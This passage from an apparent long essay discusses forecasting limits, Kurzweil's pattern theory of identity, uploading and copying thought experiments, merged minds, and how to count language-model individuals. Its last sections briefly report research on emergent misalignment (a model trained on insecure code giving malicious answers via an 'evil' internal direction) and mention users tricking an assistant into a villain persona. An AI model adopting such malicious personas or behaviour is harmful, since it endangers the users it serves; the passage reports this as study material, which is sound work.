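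There is another reason to doubt that such models reveal the atmosphere's true limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days, but small errors in the one-hour version grew in a way closer to what Lorenz's theory predicts. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. However, in a simplified system, models trained without the small scales mostly lacked the butterfly effect even when they took very short steps.

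So leaving out detail can improve a forecast of large patterns, provided the model has learned the average effect of what it omits.

### What survives beyond the horizon

Lorenz distinguished between two kinds of climate prediction. The first concerns what will happen and when, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. The second concerns what would happen under a given condition, such as how the climate would differ if carbon dioxide doubled. Neither requires a forecast of the weather on a particular day.

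Averages can remain predictable partly because separate deviations cancel. If each day's temperature typically differs from the seasonal norm by 3 degrees, independently of other days, the average for 30 days typically differs by only 3/√30, or about 0.55 degrees. Real warm and cold days come in runs, which weakens the effect. Slowly changing parts of the system, such as oceans and ice sheets, also make averages easier to predict. Lorenz wrote that we could almost certainly make an excellent forecast a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age won't have started.

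Predictions of averages have limits too. Lorenz suggested that ten-year averages might be predictable 20 years ahead but not 100. He also described systems with two or more possible long-term climates, where chance may determine which one prevails.

A forecaster of the post-Singularity world could hope for the same cancellation if billions of independent minds shaped events. If one superintelligence made the decisive choices, there would be little to average, and the forecaster would need to know its goals. Bostrom's track hypothesis resembles Lorenz's second kind of prediction because it assumes certain values and works out what would follow. Climate scientists, however, can test their models against the existing climate.

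### No comparable calculation for history

The chess and weather cases have different implications for the Singularity.

| Case | Hard or impossible to predict | Often predictable | What the prediction relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much stronger chess player | Exact moves | Who wins | A known goal, fixed rules and past results |
| Weather months ahead | Conditions on a particular day | Seasonal averages | Cancelling errors and slowly changing conditions |
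| The world after the Singularity, on the weak claim | Particular inventions and decisions | Physical limits and the need for energy | Physics, plus knowledge of goals for anything more specific |

Vinge's opaque wall is like the limit in chess. It depends on how far one mind surpasses another, and it begins when the stronger mind takes over. The weather horizon applies to every forecaster and always lies a certain distance ahead of the present. If history had a horizon of that kind, it would exist whether or not anyone built a superintelligence.

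Lorenz could calculate a prediction horizon because he had equations for the growth of errors, an estimate of the energy at each scale, and a standard for failure (a forecast no better than a randomly chosen state of the atmosphere). Vinge, Kurzweil and the 1998 critics gave nothing equivalent for history, and it's hard to see how they could have. A meteorologist can run a model twice from almost identical starting points and measure how quickly the results diverge, but nobody can rerun the twentieth century, and we have no well-tested model of society to use instead.

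Some philosophers of history argue for a limit on prediction without such measurements. History depends on discoveries, they say, and anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. This argument resembles the one about Deep Blue's moves and is limited in the same way. It rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but someone who can't design a better battery can still predict that batteries will get cheaper.

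Predictions about chess and weather also carry no risk of concept failure, because "checkmate" and "millimetres of rain" mean the same thing when the result arrives as when someone made the forecast. The terms used to predict a post-Singularity world may not keep their meaning in this way.

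## Copying a person: Kurzweil's pattern view of identity

"Person" is one of the terms in Kurzweil's forecasts most likely to fail, and he saw the difficulty. In chapter 7 of *The Singularity Is Near*, he asks "Who am I?" and answers that he is principally a pattern that persists in time. His 2024 book gives the question its own chapter. On his pattern view, a person is a continuing pattern of information, and the matter that carries it can change. Kurzweil needs something like this for people to leave their biological bodies and remain the same people. But technology that can move a pattern can also copy it, and by his own account a copy of him would be someone else.

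### What the turnover of matter proves

Kurzweil starts from the fact that the body keeps replacing its material. His 2005 book gives a half-life of about ten minutes for a microtubule, one of the protein filaments that give a neuron its structure. At that rate, only about one in 17 million of the original filaments would remain after four hours. The proteins that power the synapses last about an hour. Kurzweil concludes that he is made of completely different stuff than he was a month ago, and compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

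This is an exaggeration, because most of the DNA in a neuron stays there for the life of the cell. But the argument doesn't need complete replacement. If someone can survive losing nearly all of his matter, then keeping the same matter can't be what keeps him in existence.

The replacement of our molecules doesn't prove that keeping the same pattern is enough for a person to survive. A living body also survives this replacement, so someone who thinks a person is a living organism can accept all of Kurzweil's figures. His comparison with a stream doesn't prove it either. If an engineer arranged rocks in another valley so that the water there took exactly the same shape, there would be two eddies with the same pattern, and damming the first stream would still destroy the first eddy.

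### A copy made overnight

In *This is your brain on neural implants*, an extract from *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil (2012) asks you to imagine that, while you sleep, someone records every relevant detail of your brain and loads this "mind file" into an artificial body that looks and moves like yours. In the morning you meet the copy, whom Kurzweil calls You 2. You 2 remembers your life and is pleased with the new body. If you disappeared, your friends would be content. But you would probably refuse an offer to dispose of your old body and brain. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but a different person.

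Kurzweil gave an earlier version of the argument in *Who am I?* (2002), with two reasons why a copy of him would not be him. He might not know that the copy existed, and its experiences would diverge from his as soon as it was created. The first reason is weak because people can be ignorant of facts about themselves. For example, a man with amnesia may read a report of his own wedding without realising that he is the groom.

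The second reason shows that there are two people after the scan, but not which of them went to sleep the night before. You 2 could just as well say that you are the one who diverged. You could reply that your body stayed in the bed all night, but matter and location are irrelevant on a pure pattern view.

Kurzweil reasons that if the copy is someone else, then copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him, even if nobody noticed. In 2005 he applied this to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. If doctors rebuilt a patient with new materials, the result would be "Ray 2".

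Kurzweil has been less consistent about backups. Faruque (2025), in *Immortality through AI?*, summarises a passage from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in which people become software and need only make frequent backups to live forever. In a passage from the 2024 book, quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he still promises that once we back up our brains, "our lives will not be cut short by the failings of our biology". But restoring a dead person from a backup is the same as making the overnight copy, only later. By Kurzweil's own reasoning, the original person would still be dead, and the family would have someone very like them. A backup could help a living person if surgeons used it to repair a damaged part of a working brain.

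### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Kurzweil's other thought experiment builds on that kind of repair. Surgeons replace a small part of your brain with an electronic unit that does the same job, as they already do in a limited way for people with Parkinson's disease. Your memory may be a little better afterwards, but there is no good reason to call you a different person. You go back for more operations until nothing biological is left, and at no point do two of you exist.

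However, your brain now has the same patterns and connections as You 2's, also in a nonbiological form. Kurzweil admits that the two are "entirely equivalent". This leaves him with four claims that can't all be true:

- Copying someone and destroying the original ends that person's existence.
- Gradual replacement does not end it.
- Both procedures produce equivalent brains.
- Whether the person has survived depends only on what the final brain is like.

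Kurzweil has responded in different ways over the years. In 2002 he concluded that gradual replacement "also means the end of me". He then noticed that the body's natural turnover is a kind of gradual replacement, which would mean he was constantly becoming someone else, and he left the question open. In the 2005 book he goes through the same dilemma and asks at what point his brain would have become another person's. He gives no answer but says his philosophy is still based on patterns.

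By 2012 he had in effect dropped the claim that only the final brain matters. He argued that electronic parts would be just another example of turnover and would not interrupt a person's identity. According to Faruque, he similarly argues in the 2024 book that the continuity of "information and function" preserves the person, and that gradual replacement never produces an original and a copy that exist separately.

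This answer makes a person's history part of her identity, which means that a person is more than a pattern. Two brains could be alike in every respect, and only one would be yours because of how each came about. That isn't absurd, since a forged banknote that matches a real one atom for atom is still a forgery because the central bank didn't print it. Continuity of information doesn't distinguish gradual replacement from copying, since a scan also carries information from the old brain to the new one. Kurzweil seems to need physical overlap as well, so that each stage shares most of its parts with the one before.

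Gradual replacement also produces no rival only because the surgeons don't preserve the tissue they remove. In the 2024 book Kurzweil compares the replaced brain with the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. In an old variation, someone collects the discarded planks and builds a second ship. Suppose the surgeons kept every piece of removed tissue alive and later put the pieces back together. One candidate would then have your original brain, and the other, with the electronic brain, would have the unbroken history. Kurzweil's emphasis on continuity favours the electronic one, but the candidate with the original brain might not accept that.

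### Fast and slow uploading

Chalmers turned these two intuitions into opposing arguments. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 article on the Singularity, he uses "uploading" to mean moving from a brain to a computer. Destructive uploading might involve freezing a brain, cutting it into layers and recording how its neurons connect. Nondestructive uploading would leave the brain intact. In gradual uploading, tiny robots might each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it.

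The pessimist's argument begins with a nondestructive upload. Dave's brain survives, so there is now a biological BioDave and an uploaded DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave, and so keeps Dave's friends and possessions, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. The pessimist concludes that destructive uploading would kill Dave.

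The optimist imagines engineers replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. After one month he is surely still Dave. If each stage is the same person as the stage before, then the fully electronic Dave of month 100 is also Dave. The engineers could do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds, and there is no obvious speed at which he would stop surviving. Replacing the whole brain in an instant, a form of destructive uploading, should then preserve him too.

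A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even the slow version, spread over 100 months, replaces roughly 330 every second. A one-hour schedule replaces about 24 million every second. Anyone who claims that the lower rate preserves a life and the higher one ends it has to explain what happens at the rates in between.

A pessimist could answer that small losses add up. If each month preserved 99 percent of what was left of Dave, only about 37 percent of him would remain after 100 months. Chalmers objects that the everyday replacement of matter in our brains might then be gradually killing us too. He thinks a better reply for the pessimist is that identity carries over through the intermediate stages, so a process that skips them doesn't preserve the person. Kurzweil's later position is close to this.

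Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. In *Brain Cuttings*, the science writer Zimmer (2011) quotes his advice to go "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout". Chalmers also offered some comfort to people who die before uploading is possible. On what he called the Buddhist view, waking each morning is a bit like the start of a new person. If ordinary survival amounts to no more than that, having engineers reconstruct someone after death would be good enough. This comfort depends on doubting that we fully survive sleep, so someone who is sure that she survives every night has no reason to accept it.

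Philosophers disagree about the closely related case of a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards calling it death. Their answers largely followed their theories of identity. Those who thought identity depends on psychological continuity favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, while those with a biological view favoured death by 70 percent to 12.

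### Where the logic fails

Let A be Dave before a nondestructive upload, and let B and C be BioDave and DigiDave the next day. By the logic of identity, if A = B and A = C, then B = C. But B is not C, because BioDave may be eating breakfast in Leeds while DigiDave runs on a server in Oslo, and one individual can't both eat breakfast and not eat it at the same moment. So A = B and A = C can't both be true.

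On the simplest pattern view, anyone who carries on A's pattern is A. Since B and C both carry it on, the view implies that both are A. It must therefore be false, because one person can't be identical to several different people. A person's pattern can continue in many people, just as one mother can have many daughters, so carrying on a person's pattern isn't the same as being that person. Nobody has had to worry about this in ordinary life because each pattern has had at most one continuation.

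In an excerpt from *Artificial You* (2019) published in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates the objection with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android will take over his possessions and legal identity, while the original Jake lives out his days in a colony on the moon. He expects to wake up in the new body, but when the scan ends he is still lying in the machine in his dying body. The android has the same pattern, but Schneider argues that it is no more Jake than one identical twin is the other.

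Schneider considers adding a further condition, that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who climbs out of the scanner meets this condition, but the android could be Jake only if Jake had jumped instantly from one place to another. Schneider infers that the condition would rule out surviving any kind of uploading. That inference is too strong, because nothing jumps if surgeons replace a brain piece by piece inside the skull. Even if the new parts passed their work by radio to a distant computer, as Chalmers imagines, the mind would spread to the computer gradually. Schneider's objection therefore counts against Kurzweil's backups but has less force against his account of gradual replacement.

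A continuous path doesn't settle cases in which a person splits. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Chalmers acknowledges as a strong influence, discusses fission, in which one person becomes two. Surgeons might, for example, separate the two hemispheres of a brain and put them into different bodies, where each works well and keeps many of the original person's traits. Both halves would have continuous paths back to the same person, and neither would have a better claim to be her. There would again be two candidates, although nobody had scanned or copied anything.

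Parfit concluded that the original person is identical to neither of the resulting people, but that her relation to both contains what matters in survival. If only the left hemisphere had survived its transplant, most people who accept that one hemisphere is enough would say that she lived. The success of the other transplant doesn't change the person with the left hemisphere. We may no longer be able to call that person identical to the original, but then losing identity can't be as bad as dying. For Parfit, what matters is that someone carries on one's mental life in the right way, and two people can do that.

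According to closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being most closely continues her. DigiDave is therefore Dave if the upload destroyed Dave's brain, but not if BioDave is still alive. This fits many people's intuitions, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on what has happened to somebody else.

A defender of branching identity might instead say that a person's life can fork. Dave is the whole forked life, and BioDave and DigiDave are branches of it. A, B and C are then parts of one person, but none of these parts is identical to another. Another view is that two people existed all along and shared one body until the scan, as two bus routes may share a road until they divide.

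| Account | BioDave | DigiDave | What one has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a living organism | Is Dave | Is not Dave | A perfect continuation of your mind can be someone else |
| Closest continuer | Is Dave | Would be Dave if BioDave didn't exist | Whether you survive can depend on another being |
| Parfit's view | Is not Dave | Is not Dave | You can cease to exist without losing what matters |
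| Forked life | A branch of Dave | A branch of Dave | One person can be in two places and disagree with himself |
| Shared past | One of two people | The other | The number of people alive today depends on who makes copies later |

None of these accounts breaks the rules of identity, so logic can't choose between them.

### Whether the copy is anyone

Most of this assumes that an upload would be conscious. Chalmers argues that it would, again by imagining gradual replacement. If each new part behaves exactly like the neuron it replaces, Dave will act as he always did and say that he feels fine. His consciousness might vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, fade while he insists that nothing has changed, or stay as it was. Chalmers finds the first two hard to believe. His argument assumes that the parts reproduce everything about neurons that matters for consciousness, which people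 with a biological theory deny. It also assumes that Dave could not be badly wrong about his own experience.

The New Republic reports that Kurzweil compares a mind to a digital photograph in the 2024 book. He reasons that a picture looks the same on a floppy disk as on a memory stick, so the medium shouldn't matter for consciousness either. The comparison may help explain how a copy could have the same kind of experience as the original, but it doesn't support the idea that the copy is the same individual, because copying a photograph leaves two files.

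Experts disagree about whether digital minds can be conscious. *AI and Consciousness*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, names the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle among those who think AI consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all.

In a recent objection, Faruque reports that Islamic philosophers understand consciousness as a form of presence. In their view, a self is aware of itself before any particular thought or reflection, and this awareness doesn't represent something else the way a picture does. If they are right, Faruque argues, no symbolic or algorithmic process can reproduce consciousness, and the pattern view leaves out the self.

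A neuroscientist's description of a living brain doesn't mention presence either, only cells and signals. Faruque would still have to explain why presence accompanies these signals but could not accompany their electronic equivalents. Chalmers similarly says that we have no more idea how neurons produce consciousness than how silicon could.

If Faruque is right, gradual replacement would eventually leave no conscious person, and a demographer should not count uploads. But an upload of Dave might still hold a job, sign contracts and claim his house. Kurzweil advises assuming that a being is conscious if there is a plausible chance that it is, because otherwise we risk tormenting someone.

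### Survival, ownership and responsibility

Until now, whoever continued in your body also kept your memories, property and debts, so nobody has had to decide which of these connections counts. Copying separates them, and people may need to choose different ones for different purposes.

A court could declare that DigiDave is Dave, but a man about to undergo a destructive scan still wouldn't know whether he would survive it. Asking people who have been through it won't help much either, since a copy would sincerely report having survived whether or not it was true. Chalmers expects most people to accept gradual uploading once their friends and family have undergone it and seem unchanged. This is a plausible forecast of what people will believe, and their beliefs will affect how many of them upload.

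Some people might upload despite serious doubts that they would survive. Suppose that uploading offers 50 more years of life if it preserves the person and none if it doesn't. A woman with one year left who cares only about living longer should upload if she thinks the chance of survival is above 2 percent. If she had 40 years left, she would need to think it was above 80 percent. A forecaster could therefore expect dying people to upload first, without knowing which theory of identity is correct.

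Ownership is easier to settle by agreement. In *Mindscan*, Jake signs his possessions over to the android before the scan, and the contract holds whichever of them is really Jake. BioDave and DigiDave could sell a $600,000 house and take half each, though they couldn't divide a marriage that way. Some legal concepts don't require a full theory of the self. Faruque mentions *dhimma* in Islamic law, which refers, among other things, to a person as a bearer of obligations. A court using such a concept could assign Dave's debts to one of the copies without having to determine which one is Dave.

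The copies can't settle responsibility for crimes between themselves, because victims have a stake in it too. Suppose Dave commits fraud and then makes a copy, DigiDave. If the law holds only the original body responsible, Dave can destroy that body and leave DigiDave to enjoy the money. If it punishes everyone who remembers planning the crime, a fraud with a five-year sentence leads to ten years in prison, five for each of them. A legal system might sensibly assign property by body and guilt by pattern without contradiction, because "same owner" and "same offender" need not mean the same thing.

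Copying therefore forces choices that ordinary life never required, but it doesn't make the individual meaningless. The day after the scan, BioDave and DigiDave have separate experiences, and if both are conscious, a census can count them as two people. We can forecast how many minds will be running at noon on 1 January 2100 without deciding which earlier person each one continues. But forecasts that follow a person through time, such as those of lifespan, lifetime earnings or the chance of reoffending, need a rule for what happens when someone is copied.

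The count at noon is straightforward only if the copies stay separate, and Kurzweil doesn't expect all minds to. In a dialogue in his 2005 book, a woman speaking from 2104 says she can combine her thought patterns with someone else's and create a merged identity when she is in the mood.

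## Minds that merge and divide: what counts as one individual

Kurzweil expects machines to merge in this way routinely. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that two machines, or a million, "can join together to become one" and then separate again. He adds that they can be one and separate at the same time, and that humans call this falling in love, although our biological version is fleeting and unreliable.

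Becoming one while staying separate is a contradiction if taken literally, but it makes sense if the machines join in one respect and stay apart in another. They could pool their memories and still pursue different goals, much as a married couple can share a bank account and vote for different parties. The number of minds then depends on whether one counts sets of memories or sets of goals.

### The census of 2099

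Kurzweil had already raised this difficulty in his 1999 book, where he interviews an imaginary woman called Molly at several future dates. In 2029 she works for a commission preparing a census, and its members can't agree on who is a person. Software minds combine with one another or split into several apparent personalities. A Turing test wouldn't help, because Molly's virtual companion George could submit thousands of personalities to it. The commission resorts to requiring that a person do at least some thinking with human neurons.

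By 2099 Molly and George have merged. They can still separate their outer layers, or personalities, but they share their knowledge all the time. People now count computation instead of individuals, and the total is about 10^55 calculations per second, excluding quantum computers. Kurzweil puts his own brain at about 10^16 calculations per second, so the total equals 10^39 brains like his. The total would be the same whether it belonged to 10^39 small minds or one enormous one.

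Life expectancy is similarly hard to define. Kurzweil gives a figure of around 120 years for 2029, but by 2099 regulations require at least three backups of each mind, none more than ten minutes old. If an accident destroys a mind at noon and engineers restore it from a backup made at 11:52, a demographer could record a death and a birth, or one life with eight minutes missing. If every mind has such an accident once in 50 years, the first method gives a life expectancy of about 50 years, while the second gives no figure until some minds are lost along with their backups.

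Individuals still exist in this world. Molly has almost a billion dollars, which she thinks puts her at about the eightieth percentile, a ranking that requires a list of owners, and Bill Gates is still the richest man in the world. Kurzweil also writes that software-based humans vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons, a comparison that requires counting both groups. He may have been inconsistent, but a society could also stop taking a general census and still keep a register of owners, just as governments register companies without a theory of what a company is.

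### Divided brains and joined brains

Medicine offers two partial precedents. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. In a typical experiment, a patient stares at a dot while a researcher briefly flashes a picture of a key to the left of it. Only her right hemisphere receives the picture. Speech is controlled by the left hemisphere in most people, so she says she saw nothing. Yet her left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, can pick out a key from a tray of objects she can't see.

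Roger Sperry, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1981 for this research, concluded that each hemisphere had its own conscious mind. Outside the laboratory, though, the patients mostly behave like one person. They can move their eyes, so both hemispheres normally see the same scene, and the lower parts of the brain remain connected.

In 2017 the psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the idea of two minds. Their two patients could report, aloud or with either hand, that a shape had appeared on either side of their view, and roughly where. But they couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. Critics replied that information might pass between the hemispheres through small movements, such as a shift of the eyes, and that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side.

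The dispute is partly about how to count minds. These patients have two if systems that can't compare what they see count as separate minds, but they may have one if a mind is whatever produces a single coherent report. Decades of experiments on patients have not settled the matter, which gives us reason to doubt that closer observation will tell us how many minds a merged machine contains.

The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006, have fused skulls and a bridge of tissue connecting their thalami, which relay sensory signals to the rest of the brain. Relatives, doctors and journalists report that one twin can sometimes tell what the other is seeing or feel a touch on the other's body. In one often repeated story, Krista ate ketchup and Tatiana, who disliked it, tried to scrape it off her own tongue.

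Scientists have published little controlled research on the twins, so these reports deserve some caution. Even if they are all accurate, they don't establish that the twins' minds overlap. Signals from Krista's tongue might cause one taste that belongs to both girls, or two similar tastes, one in each. Two people who watch the same football match on television have similar experiences without sharing any. The ketchup story suggests two subjects, since only one of them enjoyed the taste. The twins do show that a brain can receive information directly from another brain and still belong to a distinct person, with her own likes and dislikes.

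### Three bodies and one decision

Different ways of counting individuals can give different totals. For example, Ana, Ben and Caro each have a body and 40 years of memories. Implants let them share their memories of 20 of those years, and a single process running across all three implants makes every decision. Each still sees, hears and feels only through their own body.

| What someone counts | Number | Where the number is useful |
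|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 3 | Food and hospital beds |
| Streams of experience | 3 | Pain and pleasure |
| Decision-makers | 1 | Contracts and responsibility |
| Memories, in units of one ordinary person's store | 2 | Data storage |

The last figure comes from adding 20 shared years to three sets of 20 private years, which gives 80 years, twice what one mind remembers. In general, if n minds share a fraction s of their memories, together they hold n − (n − 1)s times as much as one mind. A million machines that shared half their memories would hold about 500,000 times as much as one machine.

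The number of bodies can also differ from the number of streams of experience. If Ben has an operation under anaesthetic, there are three bodies but only two streams. If the three use the joint process only at work, there is one decision-maker for eight hours a day and three for the other sixteen, so the average is (8 × 1 + 16 × 3)/24, or about 2.3. We can use that average without believing in a third of a person, just as we can say that families have 1.7 children on average.

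The number of streams of experience may be fractional in a stranger way. Suppose engineers gradually widen the links until each of the three feels everything the others feel. There were three streams at the start and there seems to be one at the end, but it's hard to believe that some particular increase in bandwidth turned three subjects into one. Perhaps no whole number is correct for part of the process. One could object that a pain must either be Ana's or not, even if nobody can tell which, but this assumes that Ana is still a definite subject, which is the question at issue.

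### Shared pains and transferable votes

The number of subjects affects what we should do for them. How bad an hour of agony is may depend on how many minds feel it. Suppose a doctor has one dose of painkiller. She can give it to a stranger whose headache rates 15 on some scale, or use it to stop a headache rated 10 that Ana, Ben and Caro all feel. If the three have separate headaches, their pain totals 30 and they should get the dose. If they share a single headache and it counts once, the total is 10 and the stranger should get it.

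If three otherwise separate people shared nothing except this headache, it would spoil the hour for each of them, so counting the pain three times seems right. But if they shared every thought and feeling, they would be one mind with three names, and the pain should be counted only once. As the overlap grows, the weight of the headache has to fall from 30 to 10, and there is no obvious point at which it should.

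Minds could also change their number on purpose to gain votes. If the law gives one vote to each decision-maker, the trio can switch off its joint process a week before an election, cast three votes and merge again afterwards.

One remedy, for copying as well as merging, is to treat votes like shares in a company. Copies split the original's vote and merged minds add theirs together, so the total stays the same and nobody gains by doing either. But a mind that is one of a thousand copies must obey the same laws as everyone else with only a thousandth of the say. If it lives for centuries and becomes unlike the others, its tiny vote will look like an inherited disadvantage. Giving each copy a full vote after 20 years would be fairer to the copies, but a mind could exploit the rule by copying itself and waiting. Lawmakers will have to weigh one fault against the other, and philosophers can't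 settle the matter by finding out what a person really is.

Whole societies might also merge. A hivemind, in which millions of people shared most of their thoughts, could end much loneliness and conflict, and rejecting it merely because it isn't individual would beg the question. A more practical worry is how to leave. Kurzweil's machines join and then separate, but once Ana, Ben and Caro have a single decision process, Ana can't choose to leave, because only the whole trio makes choices. She would have to arrange her exit beforehand, for example with a timer that the joint mind couldn't switch off. To predict whether mergers will last, forecasters should consider such arrangements as well as how much people enjoy being merged.

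### What is one language model?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already raise some of these questions. Many people may be talking to "Claude" at once, and it isn't obvious whether they are talking to one thing or to many. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem, the question of which processes in language models we should attribute to the same mind. They don't assume that the models are conscious. Even someone who attributes beliefs to a chatbot as a useful fiction has to decide what the beliefs belong to.

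They take four candidates from Chalmers. The model is the abstract function fixed by its design and its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Chalmers rejects it because it doesn't change during a conversation and can behave very differently from one conversation to another. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. But hardware in New York may process one message and hardware in Texas the next, and a single chip can process several conversations in parallel. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Even this may not last the whole conversation, because a provider can switch models partway through. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances that each continue the conversation where the previous one stopped.

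The Lehigh University abstract for *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the entities we talk to as "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a conversation. Chalmers compares them to the characters in the television series *Severance*, who have separate memories for work and home.

The choice greatly affects how many individuals we count. A service might run two models on 10,000 separate pieces of hardware and handle two million conversations a day, with one conversation in ten switching once from one model to the other.

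| Unit | Number in a day |
|---|---|
| Model | 2 |
| Physical instance | 10,000 |
| Thread | 2,000,000 |
| Virtual instance | 2,200,000 |

The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) calls the search for a physical location interesting but ultimately a dead end. That may be true if the goal is to understand what a belief is, but anyone who wanted to give chatbots legal protection would first have to choose a row of the table.

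Conversations can also branch. In many chatbots, a user can edit an earlier message and continue from there, leaving two conversations with the same beginning. This resembles Parfit's fission, except that it takes seconds and requires no surgery. If the thread is the individual, philosophers have the same options here as they had for a copied human being.

### What lasts through a conversation

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a new run through the weights for each token. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step to the next. He considers this too little for a lasting mind, and calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

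Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps have much richer connections. At each step the model stores intermediate results, which later steps use through a mechanism called attention. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, step 101 has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier steps, each carrying a list of 128 numbers.

Some of what passes along these links resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote one ending in "rabbit". They found that an internal pattern for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line. If a different model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the stored pattern, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different model would be a different mind, so they favour the virtual instance over the thread as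 the individual.

Their account of what happens when the *same* model moves to another server weakens the reply to Birch. Providers usually have the new server recompute the stored results from the transcript instead of transferring them, and the results come out almost identical. So the transcript and the weights, which Birch allowed, determine nearly everything that the 64,000 links carry. The links show that each step uses far more than the visible words, but they don't show that anything survives a move beyond what the transcript and weights could recreate.

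The old question about backups and teletransporters, whether recreating a state preserves it, also applies to a conversation that moves between servers. Beckmann and Butlin accept two readings. Each server may host a new virtual instance that reconstructs its predecessor's history, or there may be one instance whose states engineers periodically rebuild. If an average conversation moves five times, there are about six times as many minds on the first reading as on the second. Measuring the hardware could not show which reading is right.

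### Characters and self-descriptions

The individual might also be a character, or persona, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to play. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in each of 275 roles. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity, then looked for the main ways the averages differed. It took 4 dimensions to account for 70 percent of the variation in the model Gemma 2 27B, and 8 and 19 in the other two models. In all three, the most important dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

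Other experiments suggest that these dimensions affect behaviour. A model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Later work traced the change to a shift along an "evil" direction in the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity further in that direction produced more bad behaviour, and pushing it back suppressed it.

Beckmann and Butlin use this evidence to propose two more candidates. A mind might be the part of one conversation during which the model keeps up one persona. A user who tricked the assistant into becoming a villain would then bring a second mind into the conversation. Or a mind might be made up of every occasion, across different conversations, when one model adopts the same persona. Then, if both models in the imaginary service always played their assistants, the two million conversations would involve only two minds.

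*This Is So Claude!* (2026) raises a good objection to this line of research. Finding a way to control a trait such as sycophancy doesn't show where one AI mind ends and another begins. Alcohol also changes many people's behavior in fairly predictable ways, but a man who is cheerful after three drinks is the same man who was gloomy before them. The persona experiments show that characters have a stable basis inside a model, but not that a change of character is a change of individual.

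Asking the model doesn't help much in deciding what counts as one individual. In a conversation that Murray Shanahan reproduces in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a user tells Claude that another instance is having a similar conversation in another window. Claude describes the pair as "two parallel instantiations of the same underlying patterns". Shanahan finds merit in such images but doesn't think we have to treat them as reports of an inner life.

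Developers can also change what a model says about itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five conceptions of what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the whole model family, a goal, or a preference. Each conception has rules for what counts as the same self and when that self ends. A model trained on the family conception treats its successors as part of itself, so being replaced by a newer version does not end that self. If training can produce any of the five answers, a model's answer is not good evidence of what the individual is.

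The answers could still matter for forecasting, because a system that treats the end of a conversation as its own end might act differently near that point from one that doesn't. The paper's purpose is to find out whether changing a model's statements about itself also changes its behaviour, whatever its other capabilities.

### What the count assumes

This literature shows that a conversation can outlast its hardware, that one piece of hardware can serve many conversations, and that a few internal dimensions capture much of the difference between characters. Using these engineering findings to count minds requires philosophical assumptions. Beckmann and Butlin's argument about changing models works best if mental states are internal representations. Someone who thinks having beliefs is only a matter of behaving predictably might see no break when a similar model takes over.

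None of this shows that any of the candidates is conscious. Beckmann and Butlin think the question of individuals can matter without consciousness, for instance in deciding who is responsible for an action. Birch, who asks what could be conscious, finds only two plausible candidates: the physical hardware and a single run through the weights. Neither lasts through a conversation in the way a user would imagine. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that the debate begins too late, because asking whether "the AI" is afraid already assumes there is something unified enough to be afraid.

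For questions of welfare, the assumption about consciousness can matter more than everything else. If only conscious beings have welfare and no language model is conscious, then the number of language models with welfare is zero, however we distinguish threads from instances. If virtual instances are conscious, the imaginary service creates 2.2 million subjects a day.

A safety engineer has good reason to count models, whether or not anything in them is conscious, because a fault in one set of weights can appear in a million conversations at once.

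## The population curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

People are far easier to count than language models, but population forecasts have also gone badly wrong. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve had a singularity, reaching infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people.

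### A formula for people who cooperate

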